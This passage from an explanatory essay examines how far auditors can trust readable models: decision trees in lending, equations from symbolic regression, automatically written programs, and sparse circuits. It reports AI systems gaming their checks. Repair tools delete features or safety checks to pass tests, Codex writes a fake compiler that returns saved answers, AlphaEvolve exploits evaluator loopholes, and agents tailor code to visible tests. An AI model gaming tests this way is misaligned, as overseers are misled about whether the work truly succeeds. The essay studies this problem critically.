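| New: low income, south | 200 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| New: higher income, north | 200 | 20 | 180 | 20 |
| New: higher income, south | 400 | 40 | 360 | 360 |

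Both trees correctly classified 780 of the 1,000 past borrowers. Among the new applicants, the income tree still correctly classifies 780, but the postcode tree only 580.

A reader could see that the trees use different features, and might reasonably guess that income matters more. They couldn't confirm this from the records, because everyone with a low income also lived in the north. If a failing local employer had caused the defaults, the postcode might have been the better guide. If two trees tie exactly, a program may take whichever column comes first in the spreadsheet, which isn't a valid reason to choose a tree even when it happens to pick the better one.

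### How far equally accurate models disagree

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) named this situation and distinguished two forms of it. In procedural multiplicity, equally accurate models work differently inside, like the income and postcode trees on the old records. In predictive multiplicity, they also give different answers for some people.

Procedural multiplicity can undermine an attempt to make a model fairer. A lender may drop postcode because it is a proxy for race, then find that the new model refuses the same applicants based on other features. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce multiplicity either. Black and colleagues show that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but argue that real models are too far from it for this to matter much.

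The number of cases on which two models disagree can't exceed their mistakes added together, because whenever they give different yes-or-no answers about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. If the best model has an error rate of *L* and the other is at most ε worse, they disagree on at most a share 2*L* + ε of cases. With 10,000 applicants and two models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, up to 2,000 people could get a different answer. If each model is wrong 25 per cent of the time, up to 5,000 could. Two similar trees would usually disagree much less than this.

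*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding how much fairness can vary across a set of models without listing them. A solver first finds the lowest possible error. Within limits on error and size, it then searches for the model with the largest gap between two groups in one direction, and repeats the search in the other direction. The gaps for all other models in the set must lie between these two extremes.

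They tried this on credit card records from Taiwan, using five random samples of 500 people. The models were scoring systems, which add up whole-number points, and decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin. Under the strictest margin, a model's error rate could exceed the best one by only 1 per cent of the gap between the best rate and the rate from giving everyone the same answer. Even so, among scoring systems with up to 15 non-zero coefficients, the predicted default rate for women ranged from 16 percentage points above the rate for men to about 6 points below it. For decision diagrams with up to seven questions, it ranged from 28 points above to 19 points below. These are averages on the data used to build the models, so the gaps could be different for new applicants.

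Requiring a shorter model can remove the fairer options. With at most nine coefficients and a 10 per cent margin, the average range for scoring systems ran from 12.4 to 0.9 points against women. The 0.9-point figure had a standard deviation of 10.8 points across the five samples, so at least one sample must have contained a model that predicted default more often for men. Langlade and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that discrimination against women is inevitable for such models.

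### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

These differences matter where US law recognises disparate impact claims, which can succeed if an equally effective practice would discriminate less. Black and colleagues argued in 2022 that a lender therefore takes a legal risk if it does not adopt the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models.

An auditor can look for such a model without knowing how the lender chose its own. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) start from the average error of the model already in use, then search the models that perform about as well for the one with the smallest gap between groups. When they applied this method to COMPAS, they found that COMPAS produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model in the comparison set.

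Lending adds a difficulty, because the lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Coston and colleagues estimate those outcomes from the people the lender accepted. This works only if the recorded features account for the difference between the two groups. If loan officers refused people because of something they noticed in an interview and never wrote down, the estimates could be wrong.

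A search might find that the rule about time in a job is as accurate as the two-year residence rule and refuses fewer people from a protected group. That would show that the lender had an alternative, but not that it knew about it. The auditor should also measure the gap between groups again on fresh data, since the gap for the fairest of a trillion trees may be small by chance.

If the search finds nothing, the result applies only to the kind of model searched. In the Taiwanese data, the short scoring systems mostly disadvantaged women on average, while the decision diagrams included some that favoured women and some that favoured men. A lender could therefore make its model look unavoidable by insisting on a narrow type.

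### Is it good to have so many models?

Rudin and colleagues welcome having many equally good trees. An ordinary learning algorithm returns one tree, and a doctor who sees a flaw in it has to ask someone to change the settings and try again. With the whole Rashomon set, a program can pick out the trees that meet a new requirement, such as never lowering a loan limit as income rises. Researchers have built a tool for browsing the set and used it to display the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data. Outsiders can also use the set to check a company's claim that no fairer model is as accurate.

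Black and colleagues see the same opportunities but worry about how to justify the result to the person it affects. A refused applicant may ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate tree that would have accepted them, and the lender can't answer by citing accuracy. Often the choice is what Black and colleagues call arbitrary, meaning the developer made it without thought, and perhaps without knowing there was a choice.

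The legal scholar Pauline Kim replies that nobody is entitled to one particular model among several equally accurate ones. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a problem when many lenders use the same model, so that the same person is refused everywhere. Both replies concern whether the lender wronged the applicant. An auditor can't use them to find out why the lender preferred this tree.

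The optimistic and critical views are compatible. A doctor may have an excellent reason for choosing one tree from the set, but an auditor can't recover that reason from the tree.

The whole set of good trees can still help separate what the data determined from what someone chose. Xin and colleagues measured how much each near-optimal tree depended on each feature. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often people went to bars was the most important feature for all the good trees, so a tree that uses it needs no special explanation. If only some of the good trees for a lender's data use postcode, the lender could have avoided using it, and the auditor can ask why it didn't.

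An owner can also exploit the freedom to choose among equally good models by presenting a readable one that only looks fair. *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, examines this danger for surrogate models.

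## Symbolic regression: did the data or the model's memory choose the equation?

Symbolic regression searches for an equation's form as well as its numbers. Researchers can list every good small decision tree for some datasets, but symbolic regression has far too many candidate equations for that. An auditor can follow every calculation in the chosen equation and may recognise it as a textbook law. But if a language model proposed the equation, it may have come from the model's training rather than from the dataset being studied.

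### How a program evolves an equation

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used symbolic regression to rediscover laws of mechanics from recordings of moving objects. Their program started with random combinations of variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It scored each equation against the data, dropped the weaker ones, and made new ones from the rest by mutation and crossover. Mutation changes one piece of an equation, such as replacing addition with multiplication, and crossover joins part of one equation to part of another. The program also tuned the constants, and it repeated the cycle many times.

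The paper's supplement, *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), traces one equation's ancestors as the program searched for the formula of an ellipse. The first, x + x − c − y, where c is a constant, fitted badly. Ten changes later the program had reached (x + y − sin x)·y + c·x². A mutation then replaced sin x with x, so the two x's in the bracket cancelled, leaving the correct formula, y² + c·x². A reader can't tell from that formula that the previous version contained a sine.

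Symbolic regression programs, like those that search for sparse trees, favour short models as well as accurate ones, because a polynomial with 1,000 adjustable numbers can pass exactly through 1,000 points, whatever they are. Schmidt and Lipson's program limited each equation to 128 operations, which still left about 10¹⁰⁸ possibilities, not counting different values for the constants. It returned about ten equations, each the most accurate it had found for its length, and the researchers picked one by hand.

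For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, accuracy jumped when the equations reached 32 parts. Equations almost twice as long were only slightly more accurate. The 32-part equation was the law of conservation of energy. Schmidt and Lipson report that the equation at the jump was an exact physical law in all their experiments. But they already knew the laws they hoped to find, so this is weaker evidence that the method works when nobody knows the answer.

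### Was the physics already in the score?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Whether that is true depends on how the program scored equations. The score measured how well an equation predicted the change in one variable relative to another. Looking only for quantities that stay constant wouldn't have worked, because sin²x + cos²x equals 1 however the pendulum moves.

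Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that the published formula for systems with more than two variables could not have worked. Take a candidate equation f and two of its variables, x and y. Let f_x and f_y be the rates at which f changes with x alone and with y alone, and let r be the measured change in x relative to y. The published method predicts r as

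(f_y + f_x × r) ÷ (f_x + f_y ÷ r).

The numerator is exactly r times the denominator, so the fraction equals r for any f. An absurd equation would therefore get the same perfect score as the law of conservation of energy.

A program with that score could have found a law only by luck, so Schmidt and Lipson probably used a different score. Hillar and Sommer think it compared r with either plus or minus f_y ÷ f_x. When y is the speed of x, the system's energy satisfies the plus version. The minus version amounts, in simple cases, to Newton's second law. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score contained the physics and that the claim of no prior knowledge appears to be false. In their supplement, Schmidt and Lipson write that they changed signs in the score to look for different types of law, which supports the guess about the signs.

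The objection is more convincing for the minus sign. For a single pendulum, the plus version only requires f to stay constant as the pendulum moves, and a program can search for a constant quantity without using Newton's laws. There seems to be little reason to try the minus version without knowing some mechanics.

Schmidt and Lipson also openly guided the search by choosing which variables to provide. Given only a pendulum's positions, the program found the equation of a circle. With speeds it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found equations of motion. The claim of no prior knowledge was therefore too strong, whichever score they used.

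The journal *Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. Their first version was *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009). An online bibliography's entry for it mentions a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year but doesn't describe the rebuttal's argument.

Putting physics into a score is fine if the researchers disclose it. *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints* (2023) adds a penalty, with a weight of 100, for equations that break a stated constraint such as a symmetry. Anyone who knows this can allow for the possibility that a symmetrical result came from the penalty rather than the data.

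### When a language model proposes the equation

In newer systems, a language model suggests the equations. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop in *A-SR*. The model reads a description of the problem and writes an equation as a short program, leaving the constants open. Ordinary software fits the constants and measures the error, and the result goes into the model's next prompt.

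Unlike random mutation, a language model can make use of the word "pendulum", so it may write down the textbook equation before it has seen any measurements. The standard test problems were 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that language models' errors on these problems dropped suddenly in the first few attempts. They took this as a sign of memory rather than gradual discovery, and built a set of 239 problems meant to be harder to answer from memory.

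Of these, 111 are Feynman equations rearranged to solve for a different variable. For example, the task might be to find an object's speed from its energy and mass, rather than to find its energy. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented but plausible ones. In chemistry, for example, a reaction's rate equation might combine the usual term −kA, where A is a concentration, with an unusual one such as kA² ÷ (1 + βA⁴).

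To test how well language models could do from memory alone, Shojaee and colleagues asked three of them for equations without giving them any data. The best model got the right form for 7.2 per cent of the rearranged problems. Two models solved none of the invented problems, and the third solved only some of the physics ones, under 5 per cent. These figures are a poor estimate of how often models recall equations in ordinary use, because the researchers had already removed rearranged problems that a language model could solve without data.

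### The same systems without their names

Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, tested recall more directly. They gave the language model Qwen3-32B data from 63 known systems, each described by equations for how its quantities change over time. The model had 100 rounds to improve its answer, and in each round it received the best equation so far and its error. It recovered 17 systems exactly when the variables had their usual names, but only two when the researchers replaced those names with labels such as x₀ and x₁ and removed other clues to the subject.

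The measurements were the same in both conditions, so most of the 17 successes must have depended on the names. The names may have prompted recall, but they could also have helped the model reason, since anyone who knows that the data describe an epidemic will look for a term for contact between infected and healthy people. Even so, the drop from 17 to two is good reason to suspect recall when a language model is given a system's name and produces a famous equation for it.

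An auditor who checked only the fit might have missed the failures, because the model's error still fell to about 0.0001 without the names. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

### A search with nothing to remember

In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a program that couldn't recall anything on the invented problems. Their copy of the benchmark had 129 of these, one more than the original count. The program used a fixed library of terms, including powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms and products, and applied them to every variable without using its name or meaning. This gave 10 possible terms for a problem with one variable and 60 for one with three. The program started with the plain variables. It then tried adding each term in turn, refitted all the constants, and kept the term that reduced the error most, repeating this step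 up to five times.

This simple search solved 77.7 per cent of the problems. A problem counted as solved if more than 95 per cent of the predictions on test data were within 1 per cent of the true value. When the same search used terms proposed by a language model instead of its library, it solved 49.8 per cent. Combining the two sets of terms gave 77.3 per cent, so the language model added nothing overall. Across four runs of each problem, the model's terms succeeded 257 times, and the library's terms also succeeded in 254 of those cases.

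The language model did help when the library contained only powers and products of the variables. Adding the model's terms raised the share of problems solved from 27.5 to 58.1 per cent. The model had little to add to the full library, which already contained nearly all the terms these problems needed.

A language model's success in finding an unpublished equation therefore doesn't show that its scientific knowledge was needed, because the equation may be new as a whole but made of ordinary parts. Researchers should run the same search without the model before crediting it. Yao and colleagues limit their conclusion to these problems, libraries and search budgets, and don't claim that language models are useless for finding equations.

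In the same study, hiding the names reduced the language model's score on the invented problems from 49.8 to 41.1 per cent. The model is unlikely to have memorised these equations whole, so the names must have helped in some other way, probably by suggesting which terms to try. This may also explain some of the drop from 17 systems to two in the test with anonymous labels.

Shojaee and colleagues' best system, LLM-SR, found the right form for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged problems in the 2025 benchmark. The latest scores on the benchmark are higher, but many use a different measure. Zhao and colleagues report how often predictions are within 1 per cent, for their own system, A-SR, and an earlier one, Deliberate Evolution. Yao and colleagues give both measures for their library and for SR-Scientist, another system that uses a language model.

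| System | Problems | Accurate within 1 per cent | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR, 2025 | Rearranged | Not given | 31.5 per cent |
| A-SR, August 2026 | Rearranged | 40.5 per cent | Not given |
| Deliberate Evolution | Rearranged | 50.5 per cent | Not given |
| A-SR, August 2026 | Invented | 48.3 per cent | Not given |
| SR-Scientist | Invented | 63.6 per cent | 7.8 per cent |
| Fixed library, July 2026 | Invented | 77.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |

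In the table, about three-quarters of the fixed library's accurate equations had the wrong form, even if we assume that every equation with the right form was accurate. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Yao and colleagues accepted a form as right only if an AI judge approved it ten times out of ten. The systems had different budgets, and A-SR and Deliberate Evolution ran on small language models, so the table doesn't show what the largest models could do.

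### When a remembered equation is right, and when it misleads

An equation that a model recalled from its training may still be correct. Many textbook equations have passed many tests, which may be better evidence than one small, noisy dataset. A good fit can even count for more if the model proposed the equation's form before seeing the data, because the form was not chosen to fit them. This does not hold if the program tried a hundred such proposals and kept the one that fit best.

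Recall misleads when a familiar law doesn't govern the system in question. Suppose biologists have a few years of counts from a lake with between 800 and 950 fish. A language model that knows the data are about a fish population will probably suggest the logistic equation, a standard model in which growth slows as the lake fills up. With N fish in the lake, the fitted version predicts a yearly increase of

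0.4 × N × (1 − N ÷ 1,000).

But suppose that this species breeds badly when there are few fish, and that the true increase is

0.0005 × N × (1 − N ÷ 1,000) × (N − 100).

| Fish in the lake | Increase under the logistic equation | True increase |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 19 | 20 |
| 900 | 36 | 36 |
| 800 | 64 | 56 |
| 300 | 84 | 21 |
| 50 | 19 | −1 |

If each count could be wrong by 20 fish, a few years of records in the top three rows can't show which equation is right. The logistic equation is also shorter, so a score that penalises length will favour it. A biologist reviewing the equation will recognise it and may well approve. But if the lake's managers rely on it and let fishing reduce the stock to 50, the population will shrink when they expect it to recover.

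### Choosing measurements that separate the candidates

Abhyankar and colleagues call two equations observationally indistinguishable on a dataset if they have different structures but fit it about equally well. In Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum experiment, for example, the program sometimes used the angle x where the exact law has sin x. At 5 degrees the two differ by about 0.1 per cent, which is easily lost in measurement error, but at 40 degrees they differ by about 9 per cent. The program found the exact form only once the swings reached roughly 40 degrees to either side.

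The program had a similar problem with the double pendulum. Given only data from fast, chaotic motion, it settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is approximately true when the pendulum moves so fast that gravity hardly matters. Given only data from slow swings, it found approximations that work for small angles. It found the exact energy law when the researchers combined the two data sets.

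A very close fit doesn't rule out the problem. Abhyankar and colleagues had a language model write and refine equations for the 63 systems by itself. The equations' median error was about 0.00000002 on the motion they were fitted to, but 3.45 when the same systems started from a new position, which is worse than always predicting the average. None of the equations had the right form.

Their own method, LLM-ACES, uses disagreements between equations to decide what to measure next. The language model receives only anonymous labels and suggests which operations to allow, such as sines or exponentials. A conventional program, PySR, then fits up to three candidate systems of equations. LLM-ACES simulates them from various starting points and looks for the point where the candidates' predictions differ most. The researchers' simulator, standing in for an experiment, supplies new data from that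 point, and the process repeats.

This works because if two predictions are a distance D apart, at least one must be wrong by at least D ÷ 2. In the fish example, the equations differ most at around 300 fish, where one predicts an increase of 84 and the other 21. At least one must be wrong by 31.5 or more, which exceeds the counting error of 20. The biologists could put 300 fish in a similar lake and count them a year later.

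On the 63 systems, LLM-ACES found the right form for an average of 70.8 per cent of the equations in each system, and on another 59 systems it averaged 69.5 per cent. On the same 63 systems, PySR found 18.7 per cent from a fixed dataset, and 62.3 per cent when a different method, with no language model, chose extra measurements for it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new data rather than the language model. But the choice of measurements matters, since PySR found only 22.6 per cent when they were chosen in a third way.

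The researchers also removed parts of LLM-ACES to see what each contributed. The full method recovered 26 of 30 systems. Choosing measurements at random reduced this to 23, as did removing the language model. A difference of three systems is weak evidence that either part matters much.

A measurement chosen this way can separate only the equations already under consideration. If every candidate for the lake ignores water temperature, they may all make the same wrong prediction. Researchers must also be able to set the starting conditions. They can do this with a pendulum, but a lender can't move low earners to another postcode to find out whether income or location explains their defaults.

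## Program synthesis: what passing the tests selects for

A computer program is easier to check than an equation about fish populations. An auditor who doubts the equation may have to wait a year for the next fish count, but anyone who has the program can run it on a new input and see the output at once. In program synthesis, software writes the program, usually by searching for one that gives the right outputs on a set of examples or tests. Many wrong programs may also give those outputs, so a pass is more informative when the tests rule out more of them.

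### One example, many programs

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, writes small programs from examples. Someone with a column of full names types "Smith" next to "John Smith", and Excel fills in the other last names. Such systems use examples because a formal specification is often harder to write than the program itself, as *RobustFill* (2017) points out.

*Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (2012) describes how the software finds every program in its language that fits the first example, does the same for each further example, and keeps the programs that fit them all. This can leave a huge number of programs. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) gives a simplified version of FlashFill's language, in which a program joins pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from the input. If the output is "Smith", the first letter can start either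 kind of piece, which gives two options. Each of the other four letters can continue the current piece or start a new one of either kind, which gives three. That makes 2 × 3⁴ = 162 programs, even if there is only one way to specify where each copied piece comes from.

The table shows five programs that fit the example.

| Program | John Smith | Mary Ann Jones | Jane Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Smith | Jones | Lee |
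| Second word | Smith | Ann | Lee |
| Everything after the first space | Smith | Ann Jones | Lee |
| Last five characters | Smith | Jones | e Lee |
| Always "Smith" | Smith | Smith | Smith |

If the user adds that "Mary Ann Jones" should give "Jones", this rules out three of the five programs but leaves "last word" and "last five characters".

The software scores each remaining program and returns the one that ranks highest. A review of the field, *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), calls this ranking crucial to making FlashFill usable. The 2012 paper describes some of its ranking choices as subjective, although its system needed at most three examples for each task it was tried on.

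Suppose the software returns "last word". Anyone can follow that program, but reading it doesn't reveal how the software ranked the candidates, or that "everything after the first space" fitted the example equally well. The rejected program would have been right for Gabriel García Márquez, whose family name was García Márquez. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (2015) treats the user as a teacher, who supplies a new example whenever the program does something unwanted. This works well for a column of 20 names, but the user may never see the mistake in a column of 20,000.

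### Repairs that deleted the feature

Automated program repair applies a similar method to faulty software. GenProg, an early system, makes random changes to a program, favours versions that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind this claim. Only 110 gave the right outputs on the tests. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error, so they accepted patches whose output was wrong. Only five of the 414 were correct, and together they fixed two of the 105 defects.

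Reading the patches showed that the search had favoured deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. Some patches looked complicated, but 104 of the 110 amounted to one of these changes. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so the program could pass every test without the feature. In the image library libtiff, for example, a safety check wrongly rejected valid input. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine.

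Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove or bypass code. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects, while GenProg did so for 18. Kali's patches were correct for three defects and GenProg's for two. This is strong evidence that the tests favored deletion, since a system that could do little else did slightly better than GenProg.

An earlier study found that programmers could maintain code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest this was because most of GenProg's patches only deleted functionality. They also saw no sign that any of the programmers had noticed the patches were wrong. The study didn't examine this, but the observation is a reason not to treat code as correct because people find it easy to work with.

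For every wrong patch that had passed the tests, the researchers wrote a new test that it failed. When they added these tests and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 patches, all wrong. After they added two more, it produced none. The added tests ruled out wrong patches but didn't help GenProg find correct ones, perhaps because its search could rarely reach any.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, found similar odds for two later systems. A defect typically had at most one correct patch, while orders of magnitude more wrong patches passed every test. If one correct patch and 200 wrong ones pass, a system that picks among them at random will be right about 0.5 per cent of the time.

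### A mistake that a reader could catch

In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg on short programs that students had written for a beginners' course (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. GenProg used one set to build its patches, and the researchers used the other to judge them. The typical patch passed all the tests in the first set but only 75 per cent of those in the second.

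One assignment was to return the middle value of three numbers. After a repair by GenProg, one student's program contained an instruction to return the third number if the second was smaller than the first. Given 6, 2 and 8, it returned 8 instead of 6. The repaired program passed all six tests that GenProg had used but failed two of the instructor's seven, one more than the student's original program had failed.

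The mistake arose because only one of the six tests, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the middle one. A reader could have rejected the instruction without seeing the tests, because the program was only 11 lines long and everyone agrees on what the middle of three numbers is. Reviewers of AI-written code today usually have more code to read and a less exact idea of what it should do.

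### AI-written code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. An AI system reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes a selection of the project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined the passing patches from three systems. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8 per cent of these patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6 per cent of the patches behaved differently from the fix.

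A patch can differ from the human one without being wrong. The researchers studied 77 of the patches that differed, with the help of the new tests, and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong.

One wrong patch was for SymPy, an algebra library. When users switched off a setting called "evaluate", SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error that their coordinates were imaginary. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the AI's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, much as GenProg had removed the one in libtiff. Comparing the two patches didn't show which was right, because that depended on functions defined elsewhere in the library. A new test exposed the difference by trying to create a point that did have an imaginary coordinate, which the human version rejected and the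 AI's version accepted.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of their objections were about style, which doesn't make a program wrong, but others were that the patch failed to solve the problem or broke other code. METR notes that the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human developer would.

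Reading gave noisy results here too. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR's figure of one half allows for this, but one reviewer's rejection still doesn't prove that a patch is faulty. A failed test doesn't prove it either. OpenAI warns that tests in such benchmarks can be too strict, because the developers wrote them to check one particular change and other solutions may also be reasonable.

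### Whole programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 larger tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not other tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones, especially in long programs. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines.

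One task was to write a compiler that translates C programs into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results, and wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised each test program and returned the saved result. This passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose the table of saved answers because it had the higher visible score.

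Anyone who read the 2,900 lines with some care would have realised that they didn't compile anything, but nothing in them showed that the search had found a real compiler and rejected it.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records couldn't find columns that another part had brought in from a second table. Each part was plausible on its own, so a reader would have had to trace how information passed between them to spot the fault. The hidden tests exposed the failure, and the researchers then read the code to find the cause.

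Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any gap between the scores as a sign that an agent has gamed the tests, because the hidden tests are harder and an honest programmer could also fail them. Their own results also suggest that gaming doesn't explain every gap. When they let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest ones may do better than these figures suggest.

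A longer search can make the problem worse. In an earlier experiment, the same team had agents speed up code for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each piece of code ran by itself, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up training of a complete model. The gap between the apparent success rate and the real one grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

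Sometimes only the record of an agent's work shows why it wrote a piece of code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing Carbon, a date-handling library, and added a condition that checks whether someone has changed the default settings. The condition looks ordinary, but the agent had designed it around the set-up of a visible test, so it might not work well in other cases. The paper also describes an agent that searched for the exact wording of its task to find an existing solution. A copied solution may be good code, and testing it wouldn't reveal that the agent had copied it.

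### Loopholes in the evaluator

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also searches for programs. A language model varies the best programs found so far, and an evaluator supplied by the user scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, when tried on 67 mathematical problems, sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator.

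One problem was to find a function that makes one integral, roughly the area under a curve, as large as possible relative to another. The evaluator estimated these integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually produced a wildly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

As a simpler example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 11 evenly spaced points. If the curve has a very thin spike of height 1 at each of those points and is 0 everywhere else, the evaluator would report an area of 1, even though the true area is almost 0.

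The researchers noticed the loophole because it raised the score by an implausible amount. If the increase had been believable, they might have taken it for a discovery. They say they would now allow only step functions, which are made of flat pieces of fixed width, because this worked on similar problems. On another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that rounds its numbers with a slower one that uses exact fractions. Even if the slower evaluator would have been too slow for the search, an auditor could run it once on the final answer.

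### Readable code that led to new mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues usually used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a good mathematical object. Those programs are hard to interpret, although people can study the objects they find. One record-breaking function has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is difficult to plot. Anyone can calculate its score, but looking at the function gives little idea of why it scores well.

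In the other mode, a program had to construct the object directly, and the evaluator averaged its scores over many sizes of the problem. One of these problems concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The lines run through a grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number, and a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other. The aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction with at most

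*p*³ ÷ 4 + 7*p*² ÷ 8 − 1 ÷ 8

points. When *p* is 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

Because the code described a general construction, the researchers could give it to another AI system, Deep Think, which derived formulas for the sizes of such sets and proved them. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

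AlphaEvolve's construction in four dimensions was close to a published one. The researchers were impressed because they hadn't given it that paper, but the paper could have been in the language model's training data. They checked the proof by hand.

People contributed more to a related problem about Nikodym sets. AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think found hard to analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and some random choices, which gave a better construction than the best previously known. One of them, Terence Tao, wrote a separate paper about it. This is good evidence that readable code is valuable as a source of ideas, since the researchers needed to understand the first construction to simplify it.

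The finished code also leaves out what people told the system. In a two-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only mediocre sets. When the researchers told it that much smaller ones were possible, it soon found better sets and eventually matched the size they had mentioned. Someone who saw only the final program might think that AlphaEvolve had found these sets without help.

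### What running a program adds to reading it

For many programs, the right output is known or easy to get, so an auditor can create as many new test cases as they like once the program is final. Anyone can pick out the middle of three numbers, and an established compiler can show what a piece of C code should do. A program that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests, but only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300. A lender can't use invented applicants to check the two-year rule's predictions, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

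These tests can still miss a whole kind of input. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests, the compiler handled over 97 per cent of the valid programs that combined several features. But it also accepted many invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid programs.

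Reading is a poor way to find a missing check like this one, because the reader has to confirm that no part of the program makes it. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 930 hours to read the whole compiler. GenProg's deletions were easier to spot because a patch shows what it removes. The statistical limit that makes short rules trustworthy doesn't help with a program this long either.

Both reading and testing also depend on knowing what the program is supposed to do. An auditor can use the definition of C to decide whether a compiler should accept a program. But a single example of "John Smith" doesn't establish what should happen to "Mary Ann Jones", so the auditor can't call "Ann" a mistake without asking the user. If someone can state the task exactly, an auditor may be able to prove that the program meets that statement for every input. But many people who ask for programs have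 only a few examples and a rough idea of what they want.

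## Sparse circuits and written specifications: whether the text is the thing that runs

A computer runs a program as written, so an auditor who reads the code is reading what will run. This is less clear for sparse circuits and written specifications. Researchers often cut a circuit out of a larger network, but the larger network produces the answers. A developer may write a specification in plain English, but people use a neural network that the developer trained with its help. In both cases, somebody has to show that the readable part describes the whole system.

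### Cutting a circuit out of a network

A neural network's weights are numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary network, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so each part affects many others and calculations are very hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

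The researchers trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons, that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

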